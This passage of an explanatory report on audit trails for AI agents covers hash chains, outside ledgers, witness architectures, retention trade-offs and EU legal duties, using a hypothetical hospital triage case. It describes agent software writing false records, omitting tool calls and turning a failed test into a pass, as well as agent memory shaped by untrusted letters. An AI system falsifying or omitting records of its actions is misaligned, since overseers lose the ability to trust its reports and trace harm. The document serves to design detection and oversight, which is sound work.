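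Sequence numbers make some gaps visible without a second count. A recorder outside the agent numbers every message that passes through a channel, such as the connection to the summariser. If the surviving entries run 411, 412, 414, then somebody removed the entry for message 413 or failed to store it. The hash chain exposes any renumbering of the remaining entries, as long as the fingerprints are also held elsewhere. Removing the most recent entries leaves no jump in the numbers, so the investigator also needs an outside record of the last number assigned.

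Certificate Transparency also gives issuers an incentive to log their certificates, because its designers intend browsers eventually to refuse any that are not in a log. A hospital could adopt the same rule by having its calendar reject any booking without a receipt from the log. The ranking behind each booking would then have to be logged before it could affect a patient.

### Entries that were false from the start

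*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain protects against false entries. The researchers added a chain to aider, a coding agent, and altered the software to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records after the software wrote them.

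The researchers made these falsifications themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often deployed agents produce false records. But they also found that the unmodified coding agent SWE-agent omits tool calls from its records in ordinary use. When a model asks for several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and requests a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. With one company's model, 19 of 28 records lacked tool calls that the model had made, and nothing in the records indicated that they were missing.

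Careful reading is a weak defence against altered records. When Dai and colleagues made one small alteration to each of 115 records, the AI reader with the fewest false alarms detected 49 per cent of the altered copies, and panels of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37 per cent.

Comparing the agent's record with a second one worked far better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the agent's software that logged all traffic with the model, the processes started on the computer, and the files changed. An entry that appeared only in the ledger suggested an omission from the agent's record, while one missing from the ledger suggested a fabrication. With rules fixed in advance, this method found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

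Recording only the traffic with the model would not have been enough. In a further experiment, the software changed a failed test result into a pass before it reached the model or the ledger, so the ledger recorded the false result too. The computer's own record of how the test process had ended exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. In the hospital, the calendar's change history could provide the same check for the booking agent.

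The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform on months of records. The need for the method is clearer, since Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### HANSARD's capture design

HANSARD, the still unbuilt architecture that Sardianos and colleagues propose, combines most of these protections.

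The design places a witness, a recording component that is not itself an agent, at each of its five capture points, such as model calls and memory writes. The witness keeps its signing key in a protected part of the processor and can't follow instructions in the text it records. Each witness numbers and chains its entries and continually publishes the roots to a public log. A gap in the numbers triggers an alarm as soon as the next entry arrives, so the hospital would learn of a missing entry in March instead of November.

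The witness on memory also raises an alarm when an agent stores something that depends on untrusted content and no check has been recorded. If the hospital had labelled letters from outside clinics as untrusted, the ranking agent's note could have triggered this alarm on 20 February. Sardianos and colleagues have not yet calibrated the alarms, and frequent false alarms could lead staff to ignore them.

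Before the system starts operating, its deployer seals and publishes a readiness profile. The profile lists the monitored channels, the known unmonitored ones, the alarm thresholds, how long the deployer will keep records, and the deployer's agreements with other organisations. Like the documentation that the ISO/IEC draft requires, it lets an investigator tell whether a missing record was lost or nobody planned to make it.

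The profile also limits which evidence tiers, from E0 to E3, a later investigation can reach. Sardianos and colleagues define three readiness levels, which apply to the patient of 10 March as follows.

| Arranged before the system started | Highest tier | What the hospital could then claim |
|---|---|---|
| **L0:** no sealed capture | E0 | The missing word may have delayed the patient. This is a hypothesis only. |
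| **L1:** a list of witnessed channels, the material needed for replay, and declared thresholds | E1 from the sealed record, E2 once replay supports it | E1: the summary lacked the word. E2: the missing word caused the later appointment. |
| **L2:** all of L1, plus standing agreements with other organisations | E3 | A named organisation, such as the hospital or the summariser's provider, was behind the cause. |

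Reaching a level makes the tier possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a hospital at L2 whose replay fails is still limited to E1. The measures HANSARD uses to test causes are a separate part of the design.

E3 requires independent witnesses because a dishonest organisation can falsify any record that it alone holds. Under HANSARD, each organisation publishes its roots continuously and discloses the content, with inclusion proofs, only under legal process. The summariser's provider and the hospital would each have committed to their own record of the 10 March call. If either later rewrote its record, the new version would not match its published root. If one had lied from the start, the two records would contradict each other. Schneier and Kelsey suggested a simpler form in 1998, in which computers enter each other's latest fingerprints in their own logs.

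Because a commitment is only a few bytes long, an organisation can also keep it for years after deleting the content.

### Working systems and their costs

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) define five conditions for a defensible audit: a usable record of each action, its context, enough information to check the action against a policy, a chain of responsibility, and evidence integrity. They grade integrity as 0 for unprotected records, 1 for append-only, 2 for hash-chained and 3 for signed. Sardianos and colleagues object that work of this kind relies on a trustworthy recorder. The falsified aider logs support this objection, because they would still score 2 out of 3 for integrity.

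Nian and colleagues include a measure of how many relevant actions appear in the record, but an auditor can't calculate it without another source for the missing actions. They acknowledge that a missing approval step, for example, may mean either that nobody approved the action or that nobody recorded the approval. As a possible remedy, they suggest explicitly marking the start and end of each phase.

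Their advantage is that they can point to a working system. Aegis intercepts an agent's tool calls, checks them against a policy, and writes signed and chained records. It doesn't record the whole chain of delegation, so responsibility remains only partly traceable. Researchers have measured the cost of Aegis and of several related systems:

| System | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Aegis | A median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call, and more than 23.1 for the slowest 1 per cent |
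| Agent Flight Recorder | A median of 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, against 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging |
| AuditWeave | 93 times the cost of adding to a plain list, but still about 44,600 events per second on one processor core |
| Hearsay's outside ledger | Storage of at least 1.08 times the size of the records it checks, and 2.78 times as the researchers stored it |

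The AuditWeave figures come from *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a library for chained audit records. The Agent Flight Recorder figures come mostly from synthetic workloads, but five real coding runs showed the same pattern.

This overhead is small for the hospital. At the median rates, Agent Flight Recorder would need about 0.3 seconds and 3.1 megabytes in total to log 6,000 steps over six weeks, not counting the letters themselves. Aegis would need about 50 seconds. At the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assume, publishing a root for every 100 events would cost about 14 cents on one of the cheaper secondary blockchains, or about 413 dollars on Ethereum's main chain.

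Cost is therefore a weak reason to leave a log unprotected. HANSARD would cost more because it adds witnesses at five points, live alarms and repeated replays. Sardianos and colleagues leave open whether an organisation could afford it at normal volumes of work.

### What the witnesses miss

A witness records only what passes through it. If a hospital clerk swapped two appointments by telephoning the scanning department, the swap would never receive a sequence number, so the record would show no gap. An agent that reached a tool through an unmonitored connection would also leave no gap. Sardianos and colleagues therefore want the deployer to list the unmonitored channels before claiming that any record is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their recorder's goals.

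They do suggest a way to make bypassing the recorder harder, though they leave it to future work. In remote attestation, a protected processor signs a statement of exactly which software it is running. An outsider could use this to confirm that the gateway for tool calls runs an unmodified, published program. Someone could still steal the signing key or act outside the protected area.

Adding witnesses doesn't help if one organisation controls them all. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that with an append-only log run within the same organisation, the investigator must still trust the operator. A hospital that runs the agents, the mail system and the ledger could rewrite all their records to match.

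The provider's records can serve as an outside check. Dai and colleagues retrieved a model provider's stored copies of 708 calls, and every one matched their ledger exactly. But the provider may delete its copies before a late harm surfaces. Under a 30-day deletion rule, its copy of the 10 March call would be deleted long before the audit. The hospital would have to routinely compare the two records, or obtain a commitment from the provider, while both records exist.

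### Proving which model ran

Even a complete and unaltered log can be wrong about which model was used. The hospital's entry for 10 March contains whatever version name the provider returned with the summary. If the provider changed the model on 3 March but kept the name, the hospital would record, sign and chain a misleading entry. The ledger would contain the same name, because it also gets the name from the provider.

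Dehghantanha and Homayoun identify the missing safeguard as model-version attestation, a verifiable, timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the model version, configuration, retrieved material and serving conditions that produced it. At the hospital, each summary would come with a signed statement containing fingerprints of the summary, the model's weights and the settings. Comparing the statements from 2 and 3 March would show that the model had changed, even under the same name.

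The statement would need evidence beyond the provider's own claim, since a provider can sign a false version name. Remote attestation of the computers that run the model is one possible source of that evidence, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun don't specify a mechanism and list the problem as open.

With attestation, the investigator would know which version to ask for and could check whether the provider supplied the right one in November, but attestation wouldn't keep the old model available either. If a provider changes models without notice and replay can't give a meaningful result, Sardianos and colleagues would withhold tier E2, so the investigator couldn't claim that the summariser caused the delay.

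## Deciding how long to keep the records

Even a well-protected log is useless on 20 November if the hospital deleted it in October. When every record has the same retention period, investigators can follow a harm back to its first action only if the delay is shorter than that period. Across many harms, the share that is still traceable is the probability of this happening:

traceable share = P(delay < retention period)

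### The retention calculation

Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution with a median of eight months. Half of all harms then lead to an investigation within eight months, half of the remainder within the next eight, and so on. If records are kept for r months, the traceable share of harms is 1 − 2^(−r/8).

| Retention period | Traceable share | Referral letters in storage |
|---|---|---|
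| 1 month | 8% | 1,400 |
| 6 months | 41% | 8,700 |
| 12 months | 65% | 17,000 |
| 24 months | 88% | 35,000 |
| 60 months | 99% | 87,000 |

The last column assumes that the hospital keeps receiving 2,000 referrals every six weeks. Extending retention from six months to twelve adds 24 percentage points and about 8,700 letters. Extending it from two years to five adds only 12 points but gives the hospital another 52,000 letters to protect.

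The distribution is illustrative, and the result depends heavily on it. Six-month retention would cover 65 per cent of harms if the median delay were four months, but only 23 per cent if it were sixteen. An exponential distribution also assumes that a harm that has not yet surfaced is equally likely to do so in any given month, which is unrealistic for a slow disease. If every harm took more than six months to surface, six-month retention would cover none of them.

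There is little real data on how long harms take to surface, and any collection of traced cases will tend to understate the delays, because a harm is less likely to be traced once its records have expired. Surveys by companies that sell log storage call for particular caution, since these companies profit when customers keep more records.

### The earliest action sets the requirement

With six-month retention, the hospital deletes the record of the ranking agent's note on 20 August. It deletes the records of the faulty summaries between 3 September and 14 October, so no relevant records remain when the audit takes place five weeks later.

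A somewhat longer period could mislead the investigators. If the hospital kept records for 265 days, it would still have every faulty summary in November, but it would have lost the record of how the note came about. The investigators would find an obvious fault in the summariser and might close the case. They could still read the note in the input to each ranking, but they couldn't tell which letters had prompted it or who had allowed the agent to store it. The hospital would need to keep records for more than 273 days to cover the whole chain.

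If the agent had stored the note a year earlier, the hospital would have needed to keep the records for 638 days, even though the patients, the summaries and the audit would be the same. A fixed period counted from the day a note is written therefore works poorly for an agent's memory. The hospital could instead count from the day the agent stops using the note. The same rule would work for system prompts and model versions, which can also influence decisions long after they are introduced.

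### What the main providers keep

In 2025 Ezell and colleagues reported that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after a detected violation of its usage policy. Both figures still appeared in the company's commercial terms in 2026. When Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a chat, the company keeps their scores for up to seven years. It keeps data that customers submit as feedback for five years.

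The 30 days are an upper limit for most models. According to the API documentation as of November 2026, Anthropic does not retain prompts and outputs by default, except those from its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. It calls these Covered Models and keeps their prompts and outputs for at least 30 days. A customer using any other model can't rely on Anthropic having a copy even the next day.

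OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if keeping them is reasonably necessary to prevent harm. It separately stores the data that a feature needs to work, which it calls application state.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API calls | At most 30 days for most models, at least 30 for Covered Models | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs |
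| Flagged content | Up to 2 years | Longer than 30 days where reasonably necessary, with no fixed limit |
| Features that store data | Batch jobs for 29 days, managed-agent transcripts until the customer deletes them | Responses for at least 30 days by default, conversations until the customer deletes them |
| Zero-retention contract | Nothing after the reply, apart from flagged content and legal duties | No customer content in monitoring logs, with an exception for suspected child abuse images, but some features still store data |

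OpenAI has to approve each customer for zero retention. Both companies exclude some features from it, so a hospital with a zero-retention contract may still leave records behind if it uses an excluded feature.

The extension for flagged content would not help the hospital. It is meant for customers who misuse a model. A summary that omits one word violates no usage policy, so a misuse classifier would have nothing to flag.

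Retention also depends on the product. For some business customers, Anthropic's default retention period is six years for transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines. In its enterprise products, Anthropic keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a period. If an administrator later shortens that period, Anthropic immediately schedules all data older than the new limit for permanent deletion. Someone at the hospital could destroy the evidence this way in August while trying to protect patients' privacy.

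Other companies in the chain may have their own retention rules. A hospital that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock has to check Amazon's terms, and data that an OpenAI model sends to an outside tool falls under that tool's policy. The hospital therefore needs to find each service's retention period. After the shortest one ends, the hospital can no longer check every link against a second copy.

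### The case for deletion

An intruder could read any record kept for investigators. One break-in would expose about ten times as many letters if records were kept for five years rather than six months, and almost all of those letters would be about patients the AI agents had not harmed.

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as its purpose requires. The principle sets no fixed period, so a hospital has to justify the one it chooses. It can argue that investigating medical errors is a legitimate purpose, but the possibility that a record may one day be useful is not enough, because that would justify keeping every record forever.

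A log of an AI system also records the people who use it. The hospital's log might show which clinicians questioned the agents' rankings, how often, and how quickly they worked. Managers could use this to monitor staff, and staff who expect that may stop writing frankly.

Cost matters less to the hospital. The 12,200 tokens in one ranking session come to roughly 50 kilobytes of text, so the 40 sessions in the affected six weeks would take up about two megabytes. That is cheap to store, though securing the text and answering requests for access cost more. For a provider with tens of billions of conversations, even storage is expensive.

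Customers take these objections seriously enough to turn down a product. In June 2026 Anthropic began to require 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for organisations with zero-retention contracts. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

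*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Microsoft and others restricted their use of the models in response to the requirement. Anthropic consulted more than 100 business customers, and many of them, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use models with data retention. In September the company announced a system that leaves the retained data in cloud storage the customer controls, and it let eligible customers use zero retention in the meantime. Under the assumed distribution, the disputed retention period would cover only one late harm in twelve.

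### The preservation order against OpenAI

In May 2025, a New York court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers later joined the suit, according to *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026).

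OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) gives the company's account of the order. The order applied to the free version of ChatGPT, several paid versions and the API, and it included chats that users had deleted. It didn't apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or customers with zero-retention API contracts, whose data OpenAI had never stored. OpenAI called the demand an overreach and appealed.

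OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, under an order that Judge Ona Wang filed on 9 October, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except logs of requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. It also preserved data linked to more than 90 websites on a list from the publishers, according to TechRound.

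The older data that OpenAI still holds under this arrangement start in April 2025. This fits a 30-day deletion rule, since an order in May could save deleted chats from the previous month but nothing older. The order came late, well over a year into the lawsuit, and was broad enough to cover many people whose chats had nothing to do with newspapers.

The next dispute was over who could read the logs. The publishers first asked for 120 million, and both sides agreed on 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that on 5 January 2026 Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order to produce all 20 million. Stein accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the limited sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order governing the material protected those interests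 adequately.

These safeguards suited the publishers' question about what ChatGPT produces across a wide range of conversations, but they would suit the hospital less well. A random tenth of its 2,000 referrals could show that the summariser was dropping the word "urgent", but on average it would include only two of the 20 excess patients. Without identifying details, nobody could connect a summary with a diagnosis.

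The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI kept what it should have. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to sanction the company, accusing it of deleting logs and concealing its ability to search them (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). As of 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which can decide claims without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

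### Keeping some records longer than others

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period, which the organisation can extend if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest longer periods where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. During the longer period, an investigator still has the full content of the logs and can establish as much as on the first day.

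Keeping riskier records for longer is better than using a single period only if the organisation can predict risk well enough. Suppose it keeps the riskiest fifth of its records for 24 months and the rest for six. It then stores as much data as it would by keeping everything for 9.6 months, which would cover 56 per cent of late harms under the assumed distribution. If the riskiest fifth accounts for 60 per cent of late harms, the two periods together cover 69 per cent. If it accounts for only 20 per cent, which means the classification has no predictive value, they cover 50 per cent. The two periods do better only if that fifth accounts for more than about a third of late harms.

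The hospital would do better to classify each use of the agent by risk, rather than each entry. The note of 20 February looked routine, but the agent was being used to decide how soon patients see a doctor, which is clearly risky. The hospital would then keep the note's record for the longer period, along with the records of everything else the agent did.

### Limiting who can read the records

Redaction removes names and other identifying details but keeps the rest of the text. An investigator could still tell that the new summariser dropped the word and how often, but not which patients were affected, unless the hospital had replaced each name with a code and kept the key elsewhere. Medical letters are hard to redact because a rare illness and a home village may be enough to identify someone. The redacted text also no longer matches the original's fingerprint, so the hospital should record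 a new commitment when it redacts a record.

Separate custody preserves the full text but stops the organisation that runs the model from freely reading it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes one such arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI requires customer-controlled storage for one form of zero retention, in which it still carries out automated safety monitoring.

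For as long as the customer keeps that storage, an investigator with access to it could establish everything the full log would show. But if the hospital is the only custodian, it controls evidence that may count against it. Handing the records to an independent custodian would avoid this, but it would mean trusting one more organisation with patients' letters.

### Holding what is left

A legal hold suspends deletion once someone expects a dispute or an investigation. It preserves the full content of records, but only those that still exist when the hold is placed. With six-month retention, a hold placed by 19 August would have saved the hospital's whole chain of records. A hold placed on 20 November would have saved only records from 20 May onwards, and both faults had ended more than a month before then.

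A hold is therefore most useful when it is easy to trigger. If a clinician had complained in July that an urgent patient was still waiting, the hospital could have suspended deletion of just the referral agents' records while it investigated. If it found nothing, it could have lifted the hold, and the extra exposure would have been small.

Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping commitments for years while the content of the records expires on its normal schedule, since the commitments may be needed in litigation after more than six months. Commitments for the 6,000 entries from the affected six weeks would take up about 0.2 megabytes. The hospital should add a random value to each record before hashing it, because otherwise someone could recover a short entry such as "routine queue" by hashing likely guesses.

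An investigator can't recover a deleted summary from its fingerprint. If someone filed a copy of the 10 March summary with the patient's notes, the investigator can confirm that it is genuine, provided the random value also survived. If no copy exists, the fingerprint shows only that the hospital once had a record, and the investigator can't tell from it whether the word was missing.

### Preserving old models and documents

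To replay an action, investigators need the logs and the model version that ran at the time, so somebody has to keep the model itself as well as the logs. Sardianos and colleagues would save the settings, the fingerprints that identify the model version, and every tool's response, so that a replay uses the calendar as it was in March.

Logs and models preserve different evidence. The hospital's medical files would normally contain the original letters long after the agents' logs had expired, so an old model would be useful even without the logs.

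| | Old models available | Old models gone |
|---|---|---|
| **Logs kept** | What each summary contained, and whether restoring the word changes the ranking | What each summary contained, but no direct test of whether the missing word mattered |
| **Logs expired** | How often the old summariser drops the word when it processes the original letters again | The letters and the late diagnoses, with no direct evidence of what the agents did in between |

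If the investigators had the old summariser but no logs, they could rerun all 2,000 letters and find that it drops the word from most letters in one template. That would be good evidence of a fault, but they couldn't be sure what the summariser had written about a particular patient on 10 March, because its output can vary between runs.

Even if a provider has preserved a retired model, investigators need a way to run it. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access, which could let investigators work at the developer's premises or through a special interface. A hospital can archive the weights and software of a model it runs on its own computers, but for a model behind a provider's API, it would need a contract that guarantees access for as long as it keeps its logs.

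The documents that agents consult need the same treatment, so that a replay uses the referral guideline that was in force in March. A document store can do this at little cost by keeping each superseded version with its dates. Guidelines, system prompts and settings rarely contain personal data, so the hospital can keep them for years with little risk to privacy. The agents' stored notes may describe patients, so the hospital has to decide how long to keep them as carefully as it does for the letters.

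## What laws require to be recorded and kept

A hospital in the European Union could delete its AI agents' logs after six months and still meet the AI Act's only fixed minimum for keeping logs, which won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. A provider has to keep its technical documents for ten years, and a patient with a slow-developing injury may have up to 25 years to sue the manufacturer of a defective product.

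### Logs and documents under the AI Act

Article 12 governs what a high-risk AI system must be able to record. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, publishes the Act article by article. As the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* has it, the system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to at least one of these purposes:

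- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system after it reaches the market
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

Article 12 lists required log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers of all other high-risk systems must decide which events to log for the purposes above. OpenTelemetry's default settings leave out the letter and the summary, and it is debatable whether such a log would satisfy Article 12. The draft standards from ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC should eventually narrow the choice of what to log.

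Two further articles of the AI Act set how long logs must be kept. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatic logs under their control. The period must be "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system and at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Both articles appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

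The wording about purpose could require keeping records for more than six months. The diseases affected by a system that ranks patients may take a year to show, so a hospital would struggle to defend six months as appropriate. But the Act gives no longer figure, and data protection law, discussed in the previous section, favors keeping records for less time, so a cautious hospital lawyer could still defend either choice.

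The condition about control leaves a larger gap. Suppose a software company sells the three agents to the hospital as one high-risk system, and the summariser calls another company's model. The software company is the provider under Article 19. The model company is only a supplier, so the six-month minimum doesn't clearly apply to its copies of the prompts and replies, and it could keep deleting them after 30 days. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The software company could use that agreement to secure longer retention if it thought to ask for it.

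Under Article 18, the provider must keep the technical documentation, its quality management records, and any decisions by outside assessors for ten years after the system first reaches the market or enters service. These documents would help the hospital's investigators find out how the provider meant the summariser to work and how it had tested it, but they would contain nothing about the patient of 10 March.

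The ten years start when the system first becomes available, regardless of how long customers use it. If a provider launched a system in 2028 and a hospital used it until 2037, the duty would end in 2038, a year after the system was last used on a patient. EU medical device law avoids this problem by counting from the last device the manufacturer places on the market.

A national authority can obtain the provider's logs under Article 21(2) by making a reasoned request. The article gives patients no such right, so they have to rely on the authority, data protection law or a court.

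### Which agents fall outside the high-risk category

All these duties apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act covers agents under its ordinary definitions of AI systems and models, not as a separate category, and that the logging duties apply to an agent only if it is high-risk.

An AI system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs a third-party assessment under other EU safety law, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and border control. A coding assistant, an agent that books business travel or one that answers questions about an online order would normally fall outside both groups. Systems used only for military purposes or by private individuals in their own lives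 are also exempt. The European Commission estimated when preparing its original proposal that 85 per cent of AI systems would face no requirements, according to its page of questions and answers. That estimate predates today's agents, so it is a poor guide to how many of them are exempt.

Whether a system counts as high-risk usually depends on what the provider intends it for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify an agent as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding such uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

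The hospital's agents are hard to classify. Annex III lists emergency patient triage and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but ranking ordinary referrals is not obviously either. The ranking agent might instead be high-risk as a medical device, if its maker intended it for a medical purpose and the device rules require an outside assessment. A vendor that sold it as office software would probably argue that it is neither an Annex III system nor a medical device.

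If one of the agents does qualify as high risk, the other two probably do too. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the draft treats combined systems as one when each system's output influences decisions. If only the ranking agent had to keep logs, the fault in the summaries would be hard to trace.

The hospital could also become a provider under Article 25, which applies when an organisation makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose. A hospital that configured a general office agent to do emergency triage would take on the ten-year duty as well as the six-month one. The original provider would have to give the hospital technical access and information about known failures, unless that provider had clearly specified that customers must not make the system high-risk.

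### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

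If a system was already on the market or in service before the relevant date, its operators come under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. A private hospital that installed its agents in 2027 might therefore never have to keep their logs under the Act. The text doesn't make clear whether a new version of the summariser, like the one of 3 March, would count as a significant change in design.

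The same regulation allows the Commission to narrow the duties for some products, including medical devices. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it may limit requirements in those areas, including Articles 12, 18 and 19. The limits must not lower the overall level of protection. A hospital can't yet know exactly which logging rules will apply to an AI system that is also a medical device.

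### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date this duty starts, because the postponement covers a different chapter of the Act. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027, so until then it is unclear how much providers will have to report.

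The timing depends on causation. As the European Commission's *Article 73* sets out, the provider must report immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. There is also an outer limit, which runs from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general
- 10 days if someone has died
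- 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure

A delay of nine months doesn't by itself put the hospital's case past the reporting deadline, because the time limit starts with awareness. It is less clear when awareness begins. On 20 November the hospital knows of 20 excess diagnoses but may not suspect the agents. If awareness began that day, the report would be due by 5 December, or by 30 November if a patient had died. If awareness requires some reason to connect the diagnoses with the agents, the time limit might start weeks later.

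Reporting a harm also requires much less evidence than assigning blame for it. Sardianos and colleagues would allow a causal claim only at tier E2, after replay or similar tests. There can be a reasonable likelihood of a causal link well before that, and for a death the provider must report as soon as it suspects a causal link. It may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Otherwise, it might wait for proof that it could no longer obtain.

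After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. In the hospital, an engineer who deleted the ranking agent's note in November as an experiment could destroy the conditions needed for replay. The rule does not cover changes made before anyone noticed the harm, such as an ordinary update in June.

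If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires reports only of infringements of fundamental rights, and harm to patients is reported under the device rules. Investigators looking for similar earlier incidents may therefore need to search both reporting systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft guidance also covers how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws.

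Under Article 26(5), a deployer, such as a hospital, that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This duty is in the postponed chapter.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties, whether or not a particular agent is high-risk. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* describes one way to meet them. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) covers models that pose systemic risk.

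The code requires more information for reconstructing an incident than Article 73 does. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what a report must include, such as the timeline, the chain of events, the model's involvement and a root cause analysis. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the related documentation for at least five years. According to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it must keep records of its wider safety and risk management for at least ten.

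The deadline for the first report suits late harms better than the AI Act's wording does. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a company has 15 days to report serious harm to health, starting from the day it becomes aware of the model's involvement. A hospital could therefore take months to work out that a model was involved, and that delay would not make the model's developer late.

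The five-year retention period covers only the file that a company assembles once it knows of an incident, by which time a 30-day deletion rule would have removed the call of 10 March. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, reports the Commission's view that early signs of an incident are often scattered or overwritten by the time a provider learns of it, and that providers should therefore document relevant information continuously. The advice does not specify how many months of ordinary traffic to keep.

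### Liability lasts longer than the logs

Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, replacing rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

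Once a patient has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, Article 9 lets the court require the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. Disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets and confidential information.

Article 10 adds presumptions, all of which the manufacturer can try to rebut:

- **Defect.** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence required, if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
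- **Causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty.** If the patient still faces excessive difficulty in proving the case, particularly because of its technical complexity, it can be enough to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

According to the directive's recitals, a product can breach a safety requirement by lacking the logging functions that the law demands. A manufacturer that ignored Article 12 of the AI Act could therefore face a presumption that its product was defective.

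A manufacturer that logged properly and deleted everything after six months is in a stronger position. The evidence is no longer at its disposal, so it can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. The patient would have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty, and courts have not yet decided how far a lawful deletion counts towards such difficulty. Deletion is also risky for the manufacturer, which may need the logs to rebut a presumption, for example by showing that the summary for a particular patient did contain the word "urgent".

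The patient has three years to bring a claim, starting when she knew or should reasonably have known of the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The final limit is ten years from the day the product reached the market, or from a later substantial modification. If a personal injury was latent and the patient could not start proceedings within those ten years, the limit becomes 25 years.

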